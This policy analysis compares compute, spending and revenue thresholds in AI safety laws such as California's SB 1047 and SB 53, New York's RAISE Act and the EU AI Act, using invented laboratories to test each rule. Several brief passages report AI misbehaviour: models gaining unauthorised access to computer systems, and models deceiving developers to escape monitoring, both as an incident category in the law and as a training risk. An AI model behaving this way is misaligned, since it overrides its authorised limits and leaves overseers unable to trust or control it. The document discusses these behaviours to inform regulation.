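Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether a threshold should depend on a model's cost and number of computations, or whether the state should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that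 the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

His point about small models is correct, and the bill's $100 million cost threshold made the problem worse. The executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost about $139,000, so a law that also requires a training cost of $100 million cannot cover a model of that size.

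The objection about settings is weaker. It makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the system. But SB 1047 addressed harms such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and a model that can help with those is dangerous wherever the wrong person can use it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, argued that to evaluate actual risk without a threshold, the state would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which start-ups could least afford. It proposed testing only models above a certain amount of compute and restricting only those that proved dangerous. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release. This two-step approach answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, since a filter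 can be crude if better tests follow. However, the filter would still miss some dangerous models, as Transformer accepted.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but used the developer's revenue instead of the model's cost.

### Which computation counts

A threshold in operations or dollars only works if all developers count the same things. Neither SB 1047's definition nor the executive order's mentioned abandoned training runs, data generated by other models, or help from a larger model.

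The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024 that would count only the end-to-end training of the final model, leaving out repeated computations and versions that a developer trains and then abandons. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that this would let developers omit much of their work, and proposes counting all of a project's technical costs and compute. Both sides have a stake in what the laws count. The Forum represents companies that such laws would regulate, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funds Casper's and Bailey's fellowships.

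Failed runs are the hardest case. A developer may train five versions of a model and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count all five, since the developer found a good version by trying several. However, the four discarded versions add nothing to what the final model learned, so counting only the final version better reflects the model's capability, while counting all five better measures the developer's resources. Casper and colleagues prefer to count all five mainly because a developer could otherwise shift work into whichever category the law doesn't count.

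Synthetic data, which other models generate, can take a lot of computing power to produce. A developer could instead pay people to write the data, which costs more but uses almost no computing power. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the law. SB 1047 instead required both thresholds to be met. Its cost threshold also counted only spending on computing power, so a developer that switched to human-written data would have reduced its total under both thresholds.

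Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, can hide even more. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, the stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. Writing before the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the executive order nor the AI Act made clear whether to count a reused model that was itself below the threshold. They suggest treating such reuse as saving up to ten times the compute.

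Casper and colleagues make an exception for models and data that someone else has released for free, because their original cost is often impossible to find out and anyone can already use them. They suggest that a regulator could still count anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. This safeguard could affect a nonprofit that publishes all its work, because its recent models would count toward its own total but not toward the total of a competitor that used them.

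Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, because they estimate that it brings a clear improvement, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4%. They also estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an existing model and continues training it, saves 20% to 76% of the compute. They caution that such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

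The table shows how some of these rules apply to a hypothetical laboratory. The laboratory used 6×10^25 operations for its final training run, 2×10^25 for abandoned versions, 1×10^25 to generate data and 5×10^25 to train a larger model for distillation.

| Counting rule | Operations counted | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 6×10^25 | No |
| The whole project | 1.4×10^26 | Yes |
| The whole project, if the larger model was another developer's free release | 9×10^25 | No |
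| Final run, multiplied by ten for distillation | 6×10^26 | Yes |

The laboratory would exceed the EU's threshold under every rule, but its position under a law using 10^26 would depend on the accounting.

A trained model can give better answers if it uses more computing power on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. They want regulators to take this into account, but that is difficult to do in advance because the developer may not know how much computing power its customers will pay for.

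Casper and colleagues also propose letting developers use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as long as they explain them in an itemised report that others can audit. Developers could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage it. A nonprofit that concentrates on safety research might benefit from this exclusion, but it would have to show that the work did not also make its models more capable, which is often hard.

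### Size and legal form in the EU AI Act

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk do not depend on the provider's size or legal form. Article 51 mentions compute and capabilities, but has no test of revenue, staff or spending. The definition of a provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* reproduces, includes any natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body, whether it charges for the model or gives it away. The Act applies when a provider places a model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. Any of the three invented laboratories would have all these duties if it released its model in the EU.

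Other parts of the Act ease the rules for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). In July 2026, the EU extended some of this relief to larger companies through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the change, describes these companies as small mid-caps, with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. They can now use simplified technical documentation and a quality management system scaled to their size, and they get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. This helps companies that sell AI for uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, but it does not remove the duties that come with a systemic-risk model.

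The definitions come from the European Commission's 2003 and 2025 recommendations, which the Council of the EU (2026) cites in its text of the Omnibus. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The figures of controlling companies count towards these limits. An enterprise is any entity engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal form, so a charity that sells services can be one. An organisation generally cannot be an SME if public bodies hold 25% or more of its capital or votes.

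C sells access to its models, so it is an enterprise. Its 500 development staff make it too large to be an SME, but it would be a small mid-cap if it had fewer than 250 other employees. Its $700 million in donations and grants would not change this as long as they don't count as turnover. B has 800 development staff, so it is too large for either category. If B had only 200 staff, it could be an SME despite its $4 billion from investors, because a company that small can qualify through low turnover, whatever the size of its balance sheet.

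A nonprofit that gives its models away and is funded entirely by donations may not be engaged in an economic activity. In that case, it could not claim the relief for small enterprises but would still have a provider's duties.

### Fines for organisations with little turnover

Turnover also affects the maximum fine. Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, interprets this as the turnover of the whole corporate group. If turnover is below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million.

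The following figures treat the invented laboratories' dollars as euros.

| Developer | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of yearly development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 million | €24 million | 4% |
| B | €150,000 | €15 million | 1.3% |
| C | €300,000 | €15 million | 2.3% |

Without the fixed amount, B's maximum fine would be less than the yearly cost of one employee. Even €15 million would pay for fewer than five days of B's development work, so the fine is a weak deterrent for a laboratory with rich investors. The same maximum would be three quarters of a small nonprofit's €20 million annual budget. If the Commission counted C's donations and grants as turnover, C's maximum would rise to €21.3 million.

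Smaller companies have better protection under Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act. An SME's maximum fine is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The Omnibus gave small mid-caps the same protection, except when they break the Act's outright bans. If C used an AI system in breach of the rules for high-risk uses, its maximum fine as a small mid-cap would be €300,000. If it broke the rules for general-purpose models, the maximum would be 50 times as high, because the protection applies only to fines under Article 99.

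These are upper limits, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider whether a fine is proportionate and appropriate. The Commission could take C's small sales into account when it sets the amount, and C could ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel the fine.

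## 2025: the argument over revenue and development spending

After he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern the most advanced AI. They published their report in June 2025, during a wider argument about whether laws should measure the developer instead of the model and, if so, whether to measure the developer's revenue or its spending.

The main proposals appeared within six weeks of each other. In May, Appenzeller and Perault argued for measuring developers by revenue. On 7 July, Ball and Ramakrishnan published sample wording for a law based on research spending. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), released the same day, gave example figures for both measures.

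Most of these writers have a stake in the answer. Appenzeller, an investing partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), attends the board meetings of start-ups the firm has funded. He and Perault discuss this in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation that a16z published after SB 53 became law. Anthropic's figures would have covered Anthropic itself, but also some smaller competitors. Ball wrote his paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

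### Two objections to measuring models

Appenzeller and Perault object to training cost mainly because several companies may share the work of building one model. One may pre-train it, another fine-tune it, and a third improve it through reinforcement learning, in which people or another model score its answers. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million on fine-tuning and uses data that cost another company $40 million to produce. A law based on training cost has to specify whether the start-up's model cost $10 million or $50 million, and the start-up may have no way to find out the other company's costs. Appenzeller compares this to working out the budget of Linux, the free operating system, which thousands of organisations wrote over decades.

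Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing power and time to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a group is safer than one large model.

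These objections weaken the case for model tests much more than the case for a test of yearly development spending. The question of who should answer for the $40 million does not arise if each company counts only its own spending. If most of a model's cost comes before the final training run, as Appenzeller and Perault say, the obvious remedy is to count the earlier costs too. Their separate reason for favouring revenue is that they do not want a large research budget to bring a start-up under the law.

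Later evidence supports their claim about costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI and the documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed their shares.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
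|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates and leave out salaries. Still, the pattern is the same at companies of very different sizes, so a law that counts only final training runs would miss most of what developers spend on compute for research.

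### Which developers each proposal covers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law sets a threshold of $1 billion a year. It counts only spending on research that aims, openly or foreseeably, at a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and match or exceed typical human reasoning or adaptability. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could choose another.

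The law would count planned as well as past spending, so it could cover a fast-growing laboratory sooner than a test of last year's revenue would. If a laboratory spent $600 million last year and has budgeted $1.2 billion for this year, the law would cover it from January. Under a revenue test, a laboratory whose sales rise from $300 million to $600 million would pass a $500 million threshold only in the following year, when its models might be two generations further on.

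Anthropic's example thresholds were annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" or research and development or capital expenditure on the order of $1 billion a year. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. The proposal combined these figures with measures of the model, such as computing power and evaluation results. Anthropic asked start-ups to comment and wanted the figures reviewed periodically. The wording doesn't make clear whether reaching either figure should be enough or whether lawmakers should pick one of the two to use.

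In May, Appenzeller and Perault did not choose a specific threshold. They criticised the $5 million revenue threshold in a Colorado proposal as far too low and pointed to much larger figures, including a $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal and the $550 billion cutoff in a federal bill about the market power of online platforms. These larger figures would have exempted Anthropic, whose sales were running at just over $5 billion a year in August 2025, according to its funding announcement. In the later conversation, Appenzeller suggested that companies can usually handle compliance once they reach about $500 million in revenue.

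The table applies the 2025 figures to the three invented developers and treats Anthropic's approximate figures as exact. A has $800 million in sales, B has $4 billion from investors and almost no sales, and C relies on donations and grants.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $500 million (Appenzeller's later figure) | Covered | Not covered | Only if donations and grants count |
| Development spending of $1 billion (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
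| Revenue of $100 million (Anthropic) | Covered | Not covered | Only if donations and grants count |
| Either $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending (Anthropic) | Covered | Covered | Only if donations and grants count |

Revenue and spending thresholds therefore cover different companies here. Neither covers C unless a law counts gifts as revenue, and Anthropic did not say whether it should. Coverage also depends on the level of the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's law would cover all three developers if its spending threshold were $500 million, and Colorado's $5 million revenue threshold would cover C on its sales alone.

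### How well each measure tracks danger

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the California report, group thresholds into four types:

- Developer-level thresholds use facts about the organisation, such as headcount or revenue.
- Cost-level thresholds use the resources that went into a model, including training compute.
- Model-level thresholds use what a model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws.
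- Impact-level thresholds use a model's reach, such as its number of commercial users.

They advise lawmakers to start from the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue may suit a law meant to shield start-ups, while tests of dangerous abilities suit one meant to prevent misuse. That summer, a California Assembly committee reasoned the same way when it added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

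Bommasani and colleagues, though, consider generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable in laws about the risks of frontier AI, because these thresholds can miss small developers such as DeepSeek and cover very large companies from other industries. *More on SB 53*, a critique of California's bill, similarly objects that the bill's $500 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not only its revenue from AI.

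Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of research excludes companies that use AI for narrow purposes, so a bank could spend $2 billion on fraud detection without being covered by the law. But the law would cover a rich latecomer that spent $1 billion on a general-purpose model and ended up with a mediocre one. One remedy they mention is to require both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and a certain level of spending, although this brings back the difficulties of counting compute.

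Ball and Ramakrishnan think spending tracks danger because the risks come from everything a large developer does. A developer might have one model that can act skilfully on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two together are not. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. This is why American law often regulates banks as organisations and drugs one at a time.

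The weakness of a spending test is that it can miss models that are cheap to develop but dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below SB 53's compute threshold but not necessarily free of risk. MiniMax and Z.ai would both fall below $1 billion in development spending unless compute made up less than about 22% of that spending. Companies that trail the leaders can also save money by learning from them. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, though they consider three companies too few to show how much followers generally save.

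Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their law would miss such developers. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they write, strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit that they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. They defend their law on the grounds that the leading developers will still create dangers of their own, which somebody has to watch. This justifies covering the leaders, but it does not make spending a good measure of how dangerous other developers are.

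Revenue does no better with cheap models, and it also misses B. The best argument for using revenue to measure danger is that sales reflect how widely people use a model, but counting users would be more direct. The EU does this when it applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A developer that gives its model away can have millions of users and no sales, and it may not know how many users it has.

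Appenzeller doubts that a model's size has much to do with its danger, because a small model trained on one subject can be very good at it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report, agree that specialised models are an exception but maintain that bigger models generally perform better. With the same computing power per question, a model with more training compute tends to do better. The two views are compatible if Appenzeller is concerned with narrow skills and Arnold and Bernardo with broad ones.

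Appenzeller also dismissed the dangers themselves, saying that models could do only very simple tasks on their own, for a few minutes or hours, and that the information they contain is already on the internet. His argument became much less convincing in July 2026, when Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Testing models directly would track their danger better than a developer's revenue or spending. Bommasani and colleagues find thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but question which evaluations are trustworthy enough. They would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter and never alone. Arnold and Bernardo suggest pairing compute with capability tests, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to order a capability-based definition of frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan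 object that a developer would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the developer under the law. This problem is smaller if compute or spending decides who must run the tests.

### Who can afford to comply

Appenzeller describes a typical start-up as seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with experience of law or politics. In this account, start-ups spend much of their investors' money on computing power, and some spend $100 million on training in their first year. Appenzeller argues that even one impact report would slow them down considerably.

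This is a good argument against a low spending threshold, but a much weaker one against a threshold of $1 billion a year. If compliance cost B $5 million a year, that would be 0.4% of its development budget. The time spent on compliance could matter more than the money for a small team racing its competitors, but B has 800 development staff.

Revenue can also make a small company look large. Appenzeller and Perault concede that a young company may have substantial sales and even larger costs. They know of one that reached annualised sales of $500 million after about 15 months, when it had only tens of employees. Appenzeller says that some companies get this far simply by accepting credit cards on a website. Perault complains that SB 53 puts such a company in the same category as Google, which has over 100,000 employees, although he grants that lawmakers might reasonably expect one of the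 smaller company's few employees to be a lawyer.

How much this matters depends on the duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from publishing information about risky activities to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. A company with 50 employees and $500 million in sales could publish the information without much trouble. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that lawmakers adjust the duties as well as the threshold, for example by requiring smaller organisations to report but not to carry out the same evaluations. Their list of possible exemptions includes one for social service providers that offer something valuable at little or no cost.

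### Checking the figures and avoiding the threshold

An outsider can check revenue more easily than research spending, because accountants and tax authorities already examine revenue. Denain and Wu say that the main obstacle to extending their comparison is a lack of reliable data on compute spending, and that their best source has been documents from companies going public. Even these documents have gaps, as Z.ai's figure covers computing services it bought from others but not the cost of machines it owns.

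Training cost is even harder to measure. Denain and Wu took research spending from the Chinese companies' filings, but had to estimate the cost of final training runs from assumptions about chip prices and efficiency. For one MiniMax video model, they estimated between $5 million and $51 million. A regulator with access to the company's records could narrow this range a lot, but total spending would still be easier to audit.

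The hard part of auditing a spending test is deciding which research counts. A company with several businesses may use the same engineers and data centres for a general-purpose model and for narrow products. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording depends partly on the foreseeable aim of the research, so a developer could argue that a project was not meant to produce a general model. A test based on a company's total revenue would not require auditors to make this judgement.

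Appenzeller expects large companies to do most of the gaming. Such a company could pay a foreign firm to train a model and release it openly, then adopt the model while claiming not to know how much compute its training used. This could get around a compute threshold, but it is less useful under a spending test because the payment is spending on AI research. The two firms could still disguise it as payment for something else.

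Mergers are a problem for any measure of an organisation's size. Appenzeller gives the example of two companies that have each spent $55 million on training and would exceed a $100 million threshold only if they merged. Two companies with $300 million each in sales would likewise exceed a $500 million revenue threshold by merging. A few companies might decide against merging for this reason, but the cost of a safety report is unlikely to stop a merger worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

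### Falling prices and growing budgets

Appenzeller calls any fixed compute threshold in a law "a time bomb". He says AI chips have become a thousand times faster in ten years, so a training run that once needed a data centre may eventually need only one machine. He and Perault also cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for models with more than a billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models were larger than that.

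He prefers revenue partly because inflation erodes a dollar threshold far more slowly than a threshold on computing operations goes out of date. But this is also true of a spending threshold, so it supports measuring money instead of operations, not revenue instead of spending. Market growth can also make a revenue threshold outdated. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in the first eight months of 2025. When a whole market grows like this, a fixed revenue threshold soon covers companies that were far below it when the law passed.

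A spending threshold can become outdated in two ways. As with SB 1047's cost threshold, cheaper computing would let a developer build a far more powerful model and still stay below it. The threshold also shrinks relative to the leading developers' budgets as those budgets grow. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A $1 billion threshold is only 2% of that figure, though the figure covers serving customers as well as research.

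The $1 billion threshold is becoming too low if lawmakers want to identify only the few leading companies, because companies far behind OpenAI can now reach it. But it may become too high if they want to identify every developer whose model could help cause a catastrophe, because such models are getting cheaper to build.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. Arnold and Bernardo regard updating as perhaps the most important part of an AI law, whatever its threshold measures. They suggest that the law limit these updates, to reassure people who fear that an agency would extend it too far. For example, updates could be allowed to cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk.

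### What the law is for

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could settle, such as how much cheaper it is to follow the leading developers than to be one of them, or how much staff time a safety report takes. The dispute over B would remain even if they settled all of these. Appenzeller and Perault want small companies to compete at the frontier and to be exempt from the law while they do, so a test that exempts B does what they want. It fails by the standard of Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to cover the frontier.

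The argument stems from a disagreement about when regulation should begin. Appenzeller would wait until a product reaches the market. Perault accepts a criticism he often heard of their May article, that passing good laws would be better than exempting start-ups from bad ones. Both would prefer laws against harmful uses of AI, which would apply to companies of every size. Their second choice is to use revenue to limit the reach of laws on development, which they would rather not have.

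Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users would have difficulty noticing. They also think laws on use can burden far more people. They cite a Texas bill that might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. They see the main purpose of a frontier AI law as letting the public and the government learn about dangers early, while experts still disagree about how serious those dangers are.

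For that purpose, spending is the better measure, because research budgets grow before sales do. A revenue test can work for a law that mainly wants to spare companies a burden, or where every important laboratory already has large sales. Ball was willing to accept a revenue test. SB 53 would exempt a company like B from its main duties, but he came to support it after opposing SB 1047, according to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

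## 2025 to 2026: three states adopt a $500 million revenue test

The three states chose to measure developers by revenue, though spending may better indicate which developers are at the frontier. California set a threshold of $500 million in September 2025. New York switched to the same threshold in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July.

### How California arrived at $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 still had no size test. It would have applied to anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, so all three invented developers would have had the same duties.

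On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second condition, which limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to the change. The committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), cites Anthropic's transparency proposal for the figure. The committee did not use the proposal's spending figure, which B would have reached. This version had no lighter duties for smaller developers, so the bill no longer covered B at all.

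The committee also cited Bommasani and colleagues' doubts about using training compute alone. Those doubts are a good reason to add a second test, but not necessarily a revenue test, which the same academics had advised against.

By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not explain why they chose the specific figure of $500 million.

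The September amendments also created a lower tier of duties for every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. They therefore reduced the duties of developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but restored some duties for those below $100 million. The table shows the effect on a developer that has trained a frontier model. The duties themselves also became lighter between versions.

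| Revenue in the previous year | Early July 2025 | Late July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| Above $500 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

After the threshold was raised, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited Bommasani and colleagues' warning about small developers such as DeepSeek. Such groups have an interest in seeing smaller competitors regulated too, but the higher revenue threshold did make the law more likely to miss small developers like DeepSeek.

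Anthropic supported the bill, telling the committee that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. The first claim is true of start-ups in general, but it does little to justify the revenue threshold, which affects only developers that have already trained a frontier model.

### What the final wording counts

Under the revenue test in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer and its affiliates must count revenue from any business in any country, because the test does not mention AI or California.

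Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer's status can change every 1 January. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2027, probably before it has finished its 2026 accounts. The law gives it no extra time to write a safety framework, although most companies would see the change coming. A developer whose revenue falls below the threshold stops being a large frontier developer the following January, even if millions of people still use its models.

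The rule on affiliates can change a developer's status faster. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue buys B in June. B would probably become large immediately, because its new affiliate's revenue exceeded the threshold in the preceding year. The wording could also be read to require that the two companies were already affiliates in that year.

SB 53 also covers start-ups that fine-tune another company's model. The operations counted for a frontier model include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, a start-up that spends $10 million fine-tuning someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer and does not need to find out what the original training cost.

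The law has no exemption for nonprofits or universities. C is therefore a frontier developer, and its tier depends on whether its donations and grants count as "gross revenues".

### What a developer below the threshold does not have to do

The table sets out the main duties in SB 53. Large frontier developers have the duties in both columns.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large frontier developers |
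|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
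| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Say nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
| Safety staff who report dangers | Do not silence or punish them, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates |
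| Fines in SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic report contains almost nothing about danger. B would have to list the languages its model supports, but would not have to say whether anyone had tested the model's ability to help make a biological weapon. The report is also due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so B would not have to publish anything about a powerful model it used only for its own research.

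Only large developers must report to the state on their internal use of models, but a developer that uses its best model only internally may have very little revenue because it doesn't sell access to that model.

B would still have to report critical safety incidents, but three of the four kinds defined in SB 53 count only once someone has been harmed. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. B would have to report such behaviour if it noticed it, but the law does not require B to look for it.

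The penalty clause further weakens the lower tier because it applies only to large frontier developers, even where a duty covers both tiers. If B failed to report an incident, it would face no fine under SB 53 itself. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence, or up to $12 million for B's $120 million training run. If B punished a member of its safety staff for reporting a serious danger, that employee could still sue and recover legal fees.

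The fines are also small for companies in the upper tier. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation.

California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this may require further legislation. The July version would have required the attorney general to propose a solution promptly if developers with fewer resources turned out to create substantial risk, but the final law does not include this duty.

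### California's yearly review

Earlier versions of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact. Unless it does, the threshold stays at $500 million and, unlike SB 1047's cost threshold, does not rise with inflation.

The department's instructions allow a different measure. Its definition must fit "well-resourced" developers, and a company with $4 billion from investors is well resourced in the ordinary sense. According to the September committee analysis, the department may consider a model's capabilities or other relevant factors as well as compute and revenue. The department must also follow any federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so Congress could also change California's test.

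The California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions until the end of May 2026 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In early August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed none (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

Governor Newsom published a different set of recommendations on 18 November, from experts he had convened under an executive order. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent safety tests throughout development, and have the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The proposals the article lists do not include a new revenue threshold. If "all AI companies"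 is meant literally, the threshold would matter much less, but legislators have often started with broad safety duties and then exempted smaller companies.

### New York replaces training cost with revenue

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act based its thresholds on the model instead of the developer's income. They were the same as SB 1047's, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The act excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. A nonprofit laboratory outside a university would have had the same duties as a company.

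Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". That objection is a reason to write the duties more precisely, but it does not explain why revenue would be a better measure than training cost. A developer can, however, determine its revenue without estimating the market price of computing power.

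New York more likely wanted to match California. According to a summary on JD Supra, Hochul and legislative leaders used SB 53 as the framework for their law. The amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, includes one of California's legislative findings almost word for word. Using the same definitions makes compliance easier for developers that operate in both states, but it also gives New York's test the same weaknesses as California's.

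Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 1047, the original Act would have covered the invented developer B but not A. Under the amended Act, A is a large frontier developer and B is not.

New York's law still differs from California's in that it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and exempts academic research. New York also dropped the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. According to the California committee, the original New York bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments lowered these amounts.

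New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules and enforce the Act, while California's Department of Technology can only advise on definitions. The New York department could clarify how developers should calculate their revenue, but a regulator cannot normally change a figure in a statute.

MultiState notes that New York also charges large frontier developers to fund its oversight. The revenue test therefore helps determine who pays for the regulator as well as who must publish a safety framework. Only A would contribute, although officials might spend just as much time on an incident at B. Basing the charge on revenue is reasonable if the aim is to collect money from developers that can easily pay. It is harder to defend if the aim is to share the cost among the developers whose work creates the risk, particularly when B has billions in the bank.

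### Illinois adds audits

Illinois became the third state with a $500 million revenue test when SB 315 became law in July 2026. SB 315 also requires audits of large frontier developers, which SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not require.

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would also have required outside auditors to check every year whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, to give a very young auditing industry time to grow. The September amendments that raised the revenue threshold removed the audit requirement.

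Audits can make a safety framework easier to enforce. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the attorney general first has to find out about the violation. Without an audit, the evidence would probably come from an employee, an incident or a contradiction between published documents. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the developer ran a promised test before releasing a model and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results.

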